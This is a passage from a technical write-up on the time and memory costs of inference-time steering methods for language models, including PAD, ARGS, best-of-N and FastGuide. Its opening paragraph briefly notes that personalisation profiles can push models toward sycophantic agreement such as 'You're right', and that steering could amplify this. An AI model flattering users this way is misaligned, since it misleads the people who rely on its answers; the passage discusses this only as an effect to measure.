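These results come from changes to the prompt alone, so they apply directly to in-context learning. They may also apply to contrast methods, because if a profile makes "You're right" more likely, the influence vector and CoSteer would amplify that effect. The study didn't test this, but a developer could test it by asking the same questions at several steering strengths.

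### Time and memory

Every method that runs a second model during generation needs extra computation for each token. Chen and colleagues measured this for PAD on one H100 graphics processor, using a base model and a reward model of about 8 billion parameters each.

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 120 s | 17 GB |
| PAD, highest-scoring token | 256 s | 34 GB |
| PAD, random draw from the top ten tokens | 358 s | 34 GB |
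| Best of ten with PAD's reward model | 1,250 s | 34 GB |

PAD takes two to three times as long as ordinary greedy decoding and needs twice the memory. All users can share the same reward model, so the memory for model weights doesn't grow with the number of users.

Newer measurements are similar. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that contrasting a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one raised the time for a set of mathematics problems from 634 to 1,273 seconds and memory from 4.8 to 8.4 GB. The time doubled even though the second model has only about a third as many parameters as the first, so using a small helper model doesn't guarantee a small slowdown. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that ARGS took an average of 14 seconds per prompt, which is about nine tokens per second if the responses were around 128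 tokens long.

In PAD's table, best-of-N with ten responses took about ten times as long as generating one. A service could generate the responses in parallel and return an answer much sooner, but this would take the same amount of computation and more memory. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* found that best-of-N used more memory than its own method, which repeatedly revises a single response.

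Developers can reduce the extra decoding time, sometimes by giving up part of the benefit. *FastGuide* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Guiding them with a reward one token at a time took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as unguided best-of-N and raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points over it. *FastGuide* made guided decoding 2.8 to 4.4 times faster by reusing earlier computations and filling in several tokens at once, with rewards within 0.75 points of the slower version's. At worst, that loss could cancel most of the gain over best-of-N.

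Prompting doesn't need the second model, but the base model still has to process the user's examples. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this for personalised reward models by storing the examples in a small set of temporary weights, so the reward model doesn't have to process them again for every response it scores.

Comparisons between steering methods should give each one a similar amount of computing time. In the time PAD takes to write one response, the base model could write two with the user's preference in the prompt, and a reward model or the user could pick the better one.
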